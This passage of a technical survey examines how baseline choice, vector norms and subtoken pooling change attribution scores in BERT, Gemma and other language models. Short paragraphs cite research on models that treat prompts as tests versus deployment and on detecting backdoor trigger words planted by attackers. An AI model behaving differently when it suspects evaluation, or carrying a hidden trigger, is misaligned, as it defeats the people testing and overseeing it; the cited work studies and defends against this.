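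The agency model is a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Enguehard also tested RoBERTa and found that MASK raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.227 to 0.405 on the film-review sentences. The disagreement therefore can't be explained by the type of model, though it might come from the task, the fine-tuning or details of the tests. An analyst can't assume that a baseline that worked on one model will work on another. Two baselines with similar averages may also highlight different words, since different words can cause equally large drops in confidence.

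Faithfulness tests also have a baseline problem, because they have to replace the features they remove. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how quickly an image classifier's output fell as they replaced the highest-scoring pixels. The ranking changed depending on what they replaced the pixels with.

Even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, the attribution method that scores best provably depends on how the test changes the pixels. Replacing pixel i with zero lowers the output by its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, so the methods that compute this product score best, including gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, so the plain gradient scores best. An analyst who picks a baseline because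 it scores well on such a test may only have found the one that best matches the test's replacement.

### Does a near-zero output make a baseline neutral?

Many researchers judge a baseline by the model's output on it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), for example, defines a baseline as an uninformative input for which the model's output is near zero. If the baseline output F(x′) is zero, the attribution scores add up to the model's output F(x), and a reader can interpret their sum without thinking about the baseline.

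But a baseline with near-zero output can still favor one feature over another. In the product example, the output is exactly zero at all three baselines, and also at every baseline of the form (c, 0). For a baseline of that form, integrated gradients gives (1 − c)/2 to x₁ and (1 + c)/2 to x₂. With c = 3, the scores are −1 and 2. By varying c, an analyst could give x₁ any score and still pass the near-zero check.

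Sundararajan and colleagues recognised that checking for a near-zero score was not enough. They pointed out that someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope so that a network's score for "elephant" was zero. If an analyst used that picture as the baseline for an elephant photo, the attribution scores could include artefacts of the doctored picture. They therefore also wanted the baseline to contain no signal. That still leaves several candidates. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that black images and random noise both score near zero but lead to different maps.

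The meaning of zero also depends on the output. If a film-review classifier outputs the probability of "positive", a value near zero means the model is almost certain the review is negative. A neutral output would be a probability of 0.5, or a gap of zero between the two logits. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) therefore look for baselines on the decision boundary, where the model favours no class. They acknowledge that different neutral baselines can still give very different scores. They propose a rule for picking one boundary point for each input, and tested the rule on synthetic data.

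A model may make a confident prediction even for an input that looks empty to people. Picard and colleagues found that their image classifier did this for most of the baselines they tried, so analysts need to measure the model's output at a baseline.

### The same choice in Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, start with all features absent and add them one at a time. A feature's score is the average change in output from adding it, over every possible order. For the product with the baseline (0, 0), the output changes only when the second feature is added, so each feature scores 0.5, as with integrated gradients.

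Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. In one example, the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

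To compute a Shapley value, the analyst has to define the model's output when only some features are present. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe three common definitions. The first sets absent features to fixed reference values. The second, called marginal, averages over reference values drawn without regard to the features present. The third, called conditional, averages only over cases that match the features present. They note that the marginal and conditional definitions agree only when the features are independent.

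Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input (1, 1), the scores are:

| Definition of absence | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional definition gives credit to x₂, which the model never uses, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. That may suit someone studying which features carry information about the prediction, but it would mislead someone checking whether the model uses x₂.

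### Baselines for generative models

Most chatbots are autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time and never train on a mask token. Enguehard suggests PAD for such models, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest PAD or zero. GPT-2 has no padding token either, and users often substitute its end-of-text token, which adds another way to represent an absent token. Recent papers have not settled on a standard. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer language and vision-language models, mentions masked and zero embeddings as possible baselines, while *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, uses the embedding of a single space.

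*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients with a zero baseline works poorly on large language models. In its example, the method gave too much weight to early tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that determined the meaning. Points near the baseline are unlike any real text, and the gradients there were large enough to dominate the average.

Researchers also use zero baselines for questions about safety. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) had two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models classify prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment" to see what makes a model treat a prompt as a test. It used a zero baseline and 50 steps to score each token's effect on the difference between the two logits. If the problem described in *Jacobian Scopes* also affects Phi-3, some of the apparent triggers may come from the baseline. One way to check would be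 to compare each prompt with an ordinary user request, which is arguably also closer to the researchers' question.

Diffusion language models have a more natural baseline than autoregressive models do. They generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps, so they are trained with a token that represents missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this MASK token as the baseline for that reason, and argues that autoregressive models have no equivalent because they aren't trained on zeros or padding as inputs.

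*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline that masks the whole prompt and keeps the text generated so far. The scores then add up to a well-defined quantity, the effect of inserting the prompt at that step. The paper also takes a positive score to mean that a token drives the model toward its target. This interpretation needs more care, because when either of two words is enough to produce the target, both can get positive scores even though their occlusion scores are zero.

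### When a different baseline means a different question

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that changing the baseline changes the question, and that a variable may look important only because its value is far from the baseline. Strictly speaking, then, attributions computed with different baselines never contradict each other. This is the estimand objection again, and it helps an author only if they state the comparison in their claim and someone has a reason to care about that comparison.

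The choice of baseline can change a feature's score. An analyst can compare the name "Eastwood" in a review with another actor's name, as Eshuijs and colleagues did in their patching experiments, or with a masked word. If a model treats every actor's name as a sign of a good review, the first comparison gives a score near zero and the second a high one. A developer worried about bias between actors needs the first comparison, while one who wants to know whether names matter at all needs the second. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction for images, testing both uninformative baselines, such as a black image, and baselines that remove a single concept from the model's internal representation.

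The choice is arbitrary when the claim gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another. The simplest case is a choice between two random draws of noise, which the analyst can avoid by averaging over many draws. Choosing between zero, PAD and the mean embedding is harder, because analysts use all three to represent a position with no information, and few readers would care about the difference. The analyst can report the result without much worry if these baselines agree, but if one gives a name in a review a negative score and another gives it a positive score, the analyst doesn't know whether the name raises or lowers the model's output.

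## Turning a vector of attributions into one number

Once the analyst has chosen a baseline, a gradient method produces one score for every number in a token's embedding, which in BERT means 768 scores per token. A heat map needs a single number per token, so the analyst has to combine the scores, usually by taking their sum, mean, L1 norm or L2 norm. The mean is the sum divided by the number of dimensions. The L1 norm is the sum of the scores' absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

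Suppose token A has the scores (3, −3, 0.5) and token B has (1, 1, 1):

| Token | Sum | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.17 | 6.5 | 4.27 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.73 |

Token B is more important by the sum, but token A is more important by either norm. The mean always ranks tokens in the same order as the sum, because all token embeddings in a model have the same number of dimensions. The two norms can rank tokens differently, because L2 squares the entries and so gives extra weight to large ones. A token with the scores (3, 0, 0) ranks below one with (1.2, 1.2, 1.2) under L1 (3 versus 3.6) but above it under L2 (3 versus 2.08).

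It is easy to overlook the step of combining attributions across embedding dimensions. Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods around five choices: how to define a feature's absence, what to compare the input with, which path to follow, which nearby inputs to try and how to pass credit back through the network. They don't include how to combine embedding dimensions. Tabular data doesn't need this step, because each column is a feature with its own score. Text does, because each word enters the model as hundreds of numbers and readers care about the word as a whole.

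### What each total measures

In the sum for token A, 3 and −3 cancel. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the scores are. If they come from gradient times input, the sum estimates the effect of setting the whole embedding to zero. The two dimensions have opposite effects on the output, so their scores should cancel in an estimate of the token's net contribution.

If the scores are plain gradients, their sum is the rate at which the output changes when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount, and there is no particular reason to care about that direction. The L2 norm is more useful because it is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves in any direction. The sum does have a clear meaning when the scores are gradient times input.

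The L2 norm of gradient times input, which some studies also use, is harder to interpret because it can change even when the model's predictions don't. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, −1) and the gradient (1, 1). The products are 1 and −1, so their sum is 0 and their L2 norm is 1.41. Suppose a developer then stores all embeddings rotated by 45 degrees and has the model first rotate them back. The predictions stay the same, but the token's embedding is now (1.41, 0) and its gradient is (0, 1.41). Both products are now 0, and so is their norm. The sum of the products is still 0, and the norm of the plain gradient is still 1.41. An analyst who wants to use the norm of the products therefore needs evidence that it works in practice.

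Small errors in the individual products can also change the sign of a signed total when the products largely cancel. For example, if 768 products have a typical size of 0.01 and nearly random signs, their absolute values add up to about 7.7, but their sum is typically around 0.3.

A norm avoids this but loses the direction of the effect, so a word that supports the prediction gets the same score as an equally strong word that opposes it. "Absolute attribution" can also mean two things. Adding token A's scores and then dropping the sign gives 0.5, while dropping the signs before adding gives 6.5.

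An analyst who averages a word's attribution scores over many occurrences must again decide whether to keep the signs. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of models that detect dementia, computes both signed and absolute averages. The signed average indicates whether a word tends to support or oppose the dementia label, and the absolute average indicates how strongly the word affects the label in either direction.

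### The same scores under a mean and a norm

Zaman and Belinkov measured how much the choice matters for models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples, three times each. Their main test of faithfulness assumed that if a model treats an English sentence and its translation alike, a faithful method should give matching words similar scores. They matched the words automatically and computed the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when the words rank in the same order in both sets and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They then averaged the correlations over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

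Zaman and Belinkov also compared the scores with words that people had highlighted as the reason for the correct label, using BERT models trained on a similar English dataset. In a third test, they measured how much the model's probability for a label drops when the top-scoring words are removed (comprehensiveness) and when only those words are kept (sufficiency). If the probability starts at 0.9, falls to 0.5 without the top-scoring words and falls to 0.8 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.1. Attributions count as good when comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is low. They removed or kept the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words and averaged the results.

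These are the results when they explained the model's top prediction:

| Method | Translations: mean | Translations: L2 | Highlights: mean | Highlights: L2 | Comprehensiveness: mean | Comprehensiveness: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.0588 | 0.7202 | 0.395 | 0.651 | 0.2945 | 0.3146 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1878 | 0.6095 | 0.473 | 0.633 | 0.3043 | 0.3098 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.0026 | 0.5664 | 0.413 | 0.653 | 0.2845 | 0.3158 |
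| Absolute gradient | 0.5676 | 0.5664 | 0.653 | 0.653 | 0.3075 | 0.3158 |
| Layer activation | 0.5552 | 0.6965 | 0.230 | 0.437 | 0.2781 | 0.3111 |

Gradient times input looks almost useless on the translation test when aggregated with the mean, but it is the best method in the study when aggregated with the L2 norm. The absolute gradient's result hardly changes because the absolute values are taken before averaging, so its mean is the L1 norm divided by a constant.

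Guided backpropagation probably offers the cleanest comparison. It differs from the plain gradient only in networks with a component called a ReLU, where it discards negative gradients. BERT-type models normally use a different component, so the method should return the plain gradient. Its L2 results match those of the absolute gradient to the last digit, which supports this. If it does return the plain gradient, the same gradient scores 0.0026 when the analyst averages its signed entries and 0.5676 when the analyst averages their absolute values.

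But the translation test may favour unsigned scores. Layer activation measures the size of the numbers inside one layer, regardless of which label the model predicts. With the L2 norm it still comes second, at 0.6965. This suggests that a score can agree across translations by tracking general properties of words, such as whether a word is a noun or a comma, without reflecting the model's decision. Methods that give each word a signed score directly, with no vector to combine, all do badly: 0.0421 for LIME, 0.1480 for occlusion and 0.2283 for Shapley values. Zaman and Belinkov concluded that gradient methods are usually more faithful than methods that remove words. Rerunning the test with the signs of the occlusion scores dropped would help check this conclusion. If the correlation jumped, much of the apparent advantage of gradients would come from the signs.

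The human highlights have a similar bias because annotators mark words as relevant without indicating whether they support or oppose the prediction. A word that strongly opposes the prediction may therefore be highlighted but come last in a signed ranking.

Comprehensiveness should favour signed scores. Suppose three words contribute +0.3, −0.3 and +0.1 to the predicted label, and these contributions simply add up. Removing the top two by signed score lowers the output by 0.4, while removing the top two by absolute score leaves it unchanged because their contributions cancel. Yet for gradient times input, the L2 norm scored slightly higher than the signed mean, 0.3146 to 0.2945, so the mean was apparently not a good estimate of the words' contributions. The order reversed when Zaman and Belinkov explained the loss instead of the top prediction, with the mean scoring 0.3072 and the L2 norm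 0.2980.

All the methods had similar comprehensiveness scores, with a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.25 on the translation test. Zaman and Belinkov attribute this to the unnatural texts left after words are removed, which add noise that hides differences between the methods. The result for layer activation fits that explanation, since it also beats the signed mean of gradient times input on comprehensiveness.

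In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how much a model's behaviour on such texts can distort the measure. They trained a second model to recognise whether an input was a complete text, only the highlighted words or only the rest. For complete texts, their system returned the original model's prediction. When it recognised a text without its highlighted words, it set the confidence in the predicted label to zero. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of one set of explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while the best method without this change scored 0.38.

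Ordinary models don't contain such a detector, but the gaps may still affect their outputs. An analyst who picks the norm with the highest comprehensiveness may be picking it for that effect.

### Planting the right answer

Bastings and colleagues avoided the problem by building models for which they knew the most important words. They invented new tokens, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts and set each copy's label according to the tokens. In the simplest version, one token made the label positive and another made it negative. In a second version, a token affected the label only if another special token was also present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. The altered copies made each dataset 20 percent larger.

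To check that a model had learned the rule, the researchers tested it on texts that all contained the planted tokens. These models scored nearly 100 percent, while models trained only on the original data scored 50 percent, the same as chance. The first group therefore relied on the planted tokens. The researchers then measured precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, using the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others.

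They ran the test on BERT and on an LSTM, an older type of network, with two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. With three rules for each collection, every configuration has nine results per model. These are the lowest and highest:

| Configuration | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, signed mean | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input, summed | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
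| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, logits | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, PAD baseline, logits | 0.14–0.79 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, MASK baseline (UNK for the LSTM), logits | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| The same with probabilities | 0.28–0.80 | 0.63–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples, words replaced by UNK | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

For BERT, replacing the signed mean of the gradient with a norm more than doubled the precision. The L1 and L2 norms worked equally well. This may be because the sum of a plain gradient's entries measures nothing of interest. The sign alone can't explain the difference, because LIME also gives signed scores and found BERT's single planted tokens at least 98 percent of the time.

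The other choices mattered less consistently. Explaining probabilities instead of logits made no real difference to the plain gradient or gradient times input, as expected, because the switch multiplies all the gradients in one text by the same number. It did change the results for integrated gradients, which averages gradients from many points along a path, because the multiplier differs from point to point. With BERT and a MASK baseline, precision on single tokens in the Wikipedia comments fell from 0.69 with logits to 0.28 with probabilities. Raising the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped, but LIME needed 1,000 samples rather than 100, especially for long texts.

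No setting was best in every case. In the LSTM trained on Wikipedia comments, the signed mean ranked the single planted token first 59 percent of the time, while the L2 norm did so only 37 percent of the time. Real shortcuts may be less clear-cut than planted ones. All the figures come from one training run per model, but for BERT the gap between norm and mean is too large and too consistent to be due to chance variation in training.

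The choice of aggregation also affected how well a debugging tool appeared to work. A 2021 study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried to find single-token shortcuts in film reviews and succeeded only 12 to 13 percent of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this poor result to the study's use of the mean. In their own experiment on the same collection of reviews, the planted token ranked first 99 percent of the time when they used the L2 norm.

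Their result supports some recent security work. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) looks for hidden trigger words that an attacker has trained a text classifier to respond to, and scores each token partly by the L2 norm of its gradient. A trigger word closely resembles a planted shortcut, and the defender needs to identify the word more than to know the direction of its effect. The same norm would be a poor choice for finding out whether a word made a model more or less likely to comply with a request.

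### Attention weights and vector norms

The choice of number has also altered conclusions about the inside of BERT. At each position, an attention head computes a vector from every token in the text, multiplies each vector by an attention weight and adds up the results:

output = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ),

where αⱼ is the weight of token j and f(xⱼ) is its vector. The weights add up to 1. Many early studies read them directly as the importance of each token. One of these, by Clark and colleagues in 2019, found that BERT gives remarkably large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of each passage. Oddly, changing those weights barely affected the model's predictions.

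*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures the L2 norm of αⱼf(xⱼ), which depends on the length of the vector f(xⱼ) as well as its weight αⱼ. If the separator has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5, its weighted vector has a length of 0.4. A word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 has a weighted vector twice as long, at 0.8.

On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the separator's large contribution disappeared. Its weights and vector lengths had a correlation of −0.69, so its vector tended to be short where its weight was large. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. These measurements support Clark and colleagues' suspicion that heads attend to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. But anyone using the raw weights as importance scores would have concluded that the separator was one of the most important tokens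 in the text.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used both measures to work out which German word a translation model had matched with which English word. In the model's best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with norms. A standard word-matching program had an error rate of 28.4 percent, so the model beats it only with norms. The choice of English word mattered even more. At each step the model reads one English word and produces the next, and an analyst can assign the attention to either. With weights, switching from the word produced to the word read lowered the error rate from 47.7 to 29.8 percent.

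A norm can exaggerate a contribution, too. If one token adds the vector (3, 0) and another adds (−3, 0.5), each has a norm of about 3, but together they add only (0, 0.5). Judged by their norms alone, both tokens would seem to matter a lot to the head's output.

### The dispute over sanity checks

An attribution map should change if someone erases what the model has learned. In early 2018, a workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues reported that maps often stayed similar, both to the eye and by rank correlation, when they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. If that were right, the maps would be of little use for debugging, since they would look much the same for a working model and a randomized one.

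In *A Note About*, a reply to the paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices, the black baseline and the use of absolute values. They had helped invent the method, so they had a stake in the answer, but their argument is easy to check. The tests used pictures of handwritten digits, in which nearly 80 percent of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores exactly zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation when all the other scores are positive, as they were after the researchers took absolute values. If two lists have zeros in the same half of their places and unrelated positive numbers in the rest, their correlation is still above 0.8.

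Sundararajan and Taly recomputed the correlation for 50 digits. When they left out the black pixels but kept the absolute values, it fell to about 0.4. It didn't fall further because the formula multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's brightness, which is the same for both networks. Multiplying the same picture by two sets of random numbers gave about the same correlation, 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included.

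The full paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), then reported the correlation both with and without the attributions' signs. For integrated gradients and gradient times input on photographs, the unsigned maps kept much of their structure as the network's trained weights were randomized, while the signed correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed by either measure, so the case against that method did not depend on the sign.

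The signed correlation shows that the scores depend on what the network has learned, while the unsigned one is closer to what people see in a typical heat-map. In the experiments, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues presented this as a warning against judging maps by eye. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that visualisations need more care and recommended separate colours for positive and negative scores. They also said they had not shown the methods to be trustworthy. The sum of the integrated-gradients scores shrinks towards zero as the network loses its training, but a heat-map that rescales its colours for every picture hides this.

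Later work found more choices that affected whether a method passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) repeats the point that integrated gradients fails the test without signs and passes with them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) introduces image tasks in which the model had to attend to one object and ignore another. Even guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, though it had failed the earlier test with or without signs.

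### Signs and norms in larger language models

Many of the results above involve classifiers like BERT, which is small by current standards. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used Gemma-2b, a Google model that generates text one token at a time. They masked the top-scoring tokens in a text, starting with 10 percent of the tokens and stopping at 50 percent, and had a second language model fill the gaps so as to change Gemma's answer. The fewer tokens the second model had to replace, the more accurately the scores reflected which tokens mattered.

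Rewriting tokens avoids the gaps that removing them leaves. An instruction-tuned Gemma model classified more than 90 percent of texts as abnormal when the researchers masked tokens, and at most 11 percent when they rewrote them.

These are the average percentages of tokens masked, with one of the three rewriting models they tried:

| Version of Gemma | Texts | Gradient, L2 norm | Gradient times input, summed | Random tokens |
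|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | Short film reviews | 33.4 | 40.5 | 44.6 |
| Trained for the task | Long film reviews | 31.0 | 36.1 | 43.8 |
| Trained for the task | News | 42.6 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| Instruction-following | Short film reviews | 41.5 | 42.9 | 44.8 |
| Instruction-following | Long film reviews | 42.3 | 41.2 | 45.4 |
| Instruction-following | News | 46.6 | 45.8 | 44.9 |

The norm was clearly better when Gemma had been trained specifically for film reviews. With the instruction-following version, which is closer to how people use such models, the norm's advantage was smaller on short reviews, and it did slightly worse than the other score on long ones. On news, neither score did better than choosing tokens at random with this rewriting model. The test may also favor the norm, because it rewards finding words whose replacement changes the answer, and a gradient norm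 measures sensitivity to change. Switching between L1 and L2 made little difference.

The choice of norm could also affect a test by changing how much of the input the test keeps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a method can seem more faithful merely because the altered input keeps more of the original information, so the paper compares methods only after fixing how much they keep. If a test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, the scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 keep 37 percent of the tokens on average. Their square roots rank the tokens in the same order but keep 53 percent. Two norms that agree on the ranking could differ in the same way.

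Generated text also makes the output harder to define. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to the answers that OLMoE, an open language model, gave to 120 factual questions. He explained the same generated tokens using their logit, probability and log probability. The three rankings of the prompt's tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, and their top-five lists shared about half their tokens on average. A language model's probabilities depend on the logits of every token in its vocabulary, so the logit and the probability can respond to different parts of a prompt. The probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together, but their rankings had the lowest correlation. The two gradients differ only by a multiplier at any single point, but that multiplier changes along the path over which integrated gradients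 averages, as in the experiments with BERT.

Nguyen also summed absolute scores and found that the question received 25 percent of the total, the model's own earlier output 29 percent, the system prompt 10 percent and formatting tokens 36 percent. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it can make a long stretch of text look important when its net effect is small. Ten tokens that alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 have an absolute total of 1.0 and a signed total of zero. An analyst who wants to know whether the question or the earlier output pushed the model towards its answer therefore needs the signed totals as well.

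## Pooling scores over subtokens, words and sentences

Norms and sums turn each token's vector into one score, but when the tokenizer has split a word, as it did with "Eastwood", the analyst still has to pool the scores of the subtokens. The five common rules are to take the sum, mean or maximum of the scores, or to keep only the score of the first or last subtoken.

Suppose a text has two words. One is a single token with a score of 0.5, and the other has three subtokens with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1:

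| Rule | One-piece word | Three-piece word | Both words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Last | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The split word ranks higher under the sum, the maximum and the first subtoken, but lower under the mean and the last subtoken.

### What the sum preserves and what it favours

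If the scores come from a method with completeness, such as integrated gradients, the model's output is 1.3 higher for this text than for the baseline. Only the sum gives word scores that add up to 1.3, and its total is the same however the analyst groups the tokens. The mean depends on the grouping, since averaging the two word scores gives 0.38 and averaging all four token scores gives 0.33.

A drawback of summing is that the total tends to grow with the number of pieces. Norms are never negative, so even an irrelevant subtoken usually gets a small positive score. If that score is 0.1, an irrelevant name with six pieces gets 0.6 and outranks a relevant one-piece word with 0.5. Signed scores partly cancel, so their random noise grows only with the square root of the number of pieces, but a six-piece word still has about 2.4 times as much noise as a one-piece word.

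The maximum has a similar bias. If a text has 20 one-piece words and one name split into five pieces, and all 25 tokens get random scores, the name has the highest-scoring token 20 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for each of the other words. If each word takes the score of its first or last subtoken instead, every word has the same chance of ranking first, about 5 percent. Taking the mean makes the name less likely to rank first than the other words, because an average of five random scores is rarely extreme. An analyst can measure this bias in a real text by shuffling the scores among the tokens many times and counting how often each word ranks first.

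Tokenizers mostly split rare words and names, which are often the words an analyst cares about. If one actor's name is a single token and another's is split into four, the second may get a higher summed score even if the model treats the two actors alike.

How often a tokenizer splits words also depends on the language. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, found that mBERT's tokenizer split 14 percent of English words, 31 percent of German, 67 percent of Finnish and 76 percent of Korean. English words averaged 1.25 subtokens and Korean words 2.44. Summing norms over subtokens could therefore make single words look more important in Korean than in English only because of the tokenizer.

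Comparisons between models have the same problem. Ács and colleagues also ran 2,800 test words through XLM-R's tokenizer. The two tokenizers treated only 58 of the words identically, and they left 51 of those whole. If the models seem to rely on different words, part of the difference may come from how the pooling rule interacts with the two tokenizers.

### Pooling before or after taking the norm

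The analyst can pool the subtokens' vectors and then take a norm, or take each vector's norm and then pool. Suppose two subtokens have the vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 1). Adding them gives (0, 1), which has an L2 norm of 1. Their separate norms, 2 and 2.24, add up to 4.24. Taking the norms first can never give a smaller total, because it prevents the vectors from cancelling. If the analyst adds up each vector's entries instead of taking a norm, the order makes no difference, and the result is 1 either way.

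If the vectors are gradients, the norm of the sum, 1, is the fastest rate at which the output can change when both embeddings move by the same small vector. The sum of the norms, 4.24, is the fastest rate when each embedding can move equally far in its own best direction. A third option is to join the two vectors into (2, 0, −2, 1) and take the norm, which is 3. This is the fastest rate when the two embeddings share a fixed total amount of movement. It most closely matches what the norm measures for a single token, and it grows more slowly with the number of pieces than the sum of the norms does.

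### Scoring a split word as one unit

An attribution method can also treat the whole word as one unit from the start. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides every internal vector of a language model into one part per input token. It carries the parts through the layers while keeping the attention weights and neuron activations fixed, so the final scores add up to the output's logit. To score a word, it gives all the word's subtokens a single shared part.

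One of their examples is the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The tokenizer splits the first name in two, with scores of −0.01 and 1.31, and the surname in three, with scores of 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36. These are the word scores under each rule, alongside those that DePass gives the words as units:

| Rule | Danielle | Darrieux | mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.30 | 6.05 | 2.09 |
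| Mean | 0.65 | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| Maximum | 1.31 | 2.69 | 2.09 |
| First | −0.01 | 2.00 | 2.09 |
| Last | 1.31 | 1.36 | 2.09 |
| Word as one unit | 1.85 | 4.12 | 2.29 |

"Tongue" ranks first in every case, with a score of nearly 10. The surname, which does the most to identify the person, ranks second when its scores are summed, when the maximum is taken, and when it is treated as one unit. Under the other three rules, it ranks below "mother".

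The sum and the one-unit version both total about 22.2 over the whole prompt, but the surname's share is almost 2 points smaller when it is one unit. This is probably because DePass divides each neuron's output among the parts with a softmax, a function that gives every part a positive share. Suppose a text consists of a three-piece surname and three other tokens, and a neuron responds to none of them. The surname gets three of six equal shares if its pieces are separate, but only one of four if they form a unit. The tokenizer can therefore affect the scores before the analyst pools anything.

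Treating a word as one unit raised the score of "Danielle" from 1.30 to 1.85 and lowered the score of "Catalonia" from 7.43 to 6.38. Hong and colleagues give only these two examples of this kind, which are too few to show which rule is more faithful. They ran their main faithfulness tests on subtokens.

### Evidence from probing

Research on probing has compared pooling rules more thoroughly. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property of a word from a model's internal vectors, so the researcher has to pool vectors rather than scores. Ács and colleagues compared nine pooling methods in nine languages. These are some of their accuracies for mBERT, in percent:

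| Task | First subtoken | Last subtoken |
|---|---|---|
| Case of Finnish nouns | 33.0 | 90.7 |
| Gender of Czech adjectives | 41.5 | 77.1 |
| Case of Arabic nouns | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 84.8 | 93.6 |
| Named entities, English | 91.0 | 90.7 |

Finnish marks case with a word's ending, so a researcher who used only the first subtoken might conclude that mBERT barely represents case. For named entities, the choice of pooling rule hardly matters. Two earlier teams compared several rules on sentence parsing and reported little or no difference, but that evidently does not hold for every task. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three rules, especially for languages other than English.

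These results suggest that keeping only one subtoken's attribution score is risky, because the pieces of a word can carry very different information. They don't show which pooling rule is best for attribution, because researchers can compare rules for a probe by its accuracy, but an attribution score usually has no correct answer to check it against.

No study has yet directly tested the five rules on attribution scores. Bastings and colleagues planted tokens that determined the label, but they invented a new token for each planted word, so there were no subtoken scores to pool. A researcher could adapt their experiment by planting words that the tokenizer splits into two, three or six pieces and measuring how often each rule ranks them first. Planting irrelevant words with the same numbers of pieces would show how often each rule picks out a word merely because it is split.

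### When the model predicts a split word

The word being predicted can also have several subtokens. In *Explanations of Deep Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025) used attribution scores to predict the brain activity of 147 people listening to stories. The scores measured how much earlier words contributed to a language model's prediction of the next word. The researchers took a norm for each subtoken of an earlier word and added the norms, so the score for "notebook" was the total for "not" and "ebook". But if the next word had several subtokens, they explained only the prediction of the first.

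If the next word is "Eastwood", split as before, this explains why the model predicted "East", which could also have begun "Eastbourne". One can instead explain the whole word by adding the log probabilities of its pieces. The gradients of these log probabilities add up in the same way.

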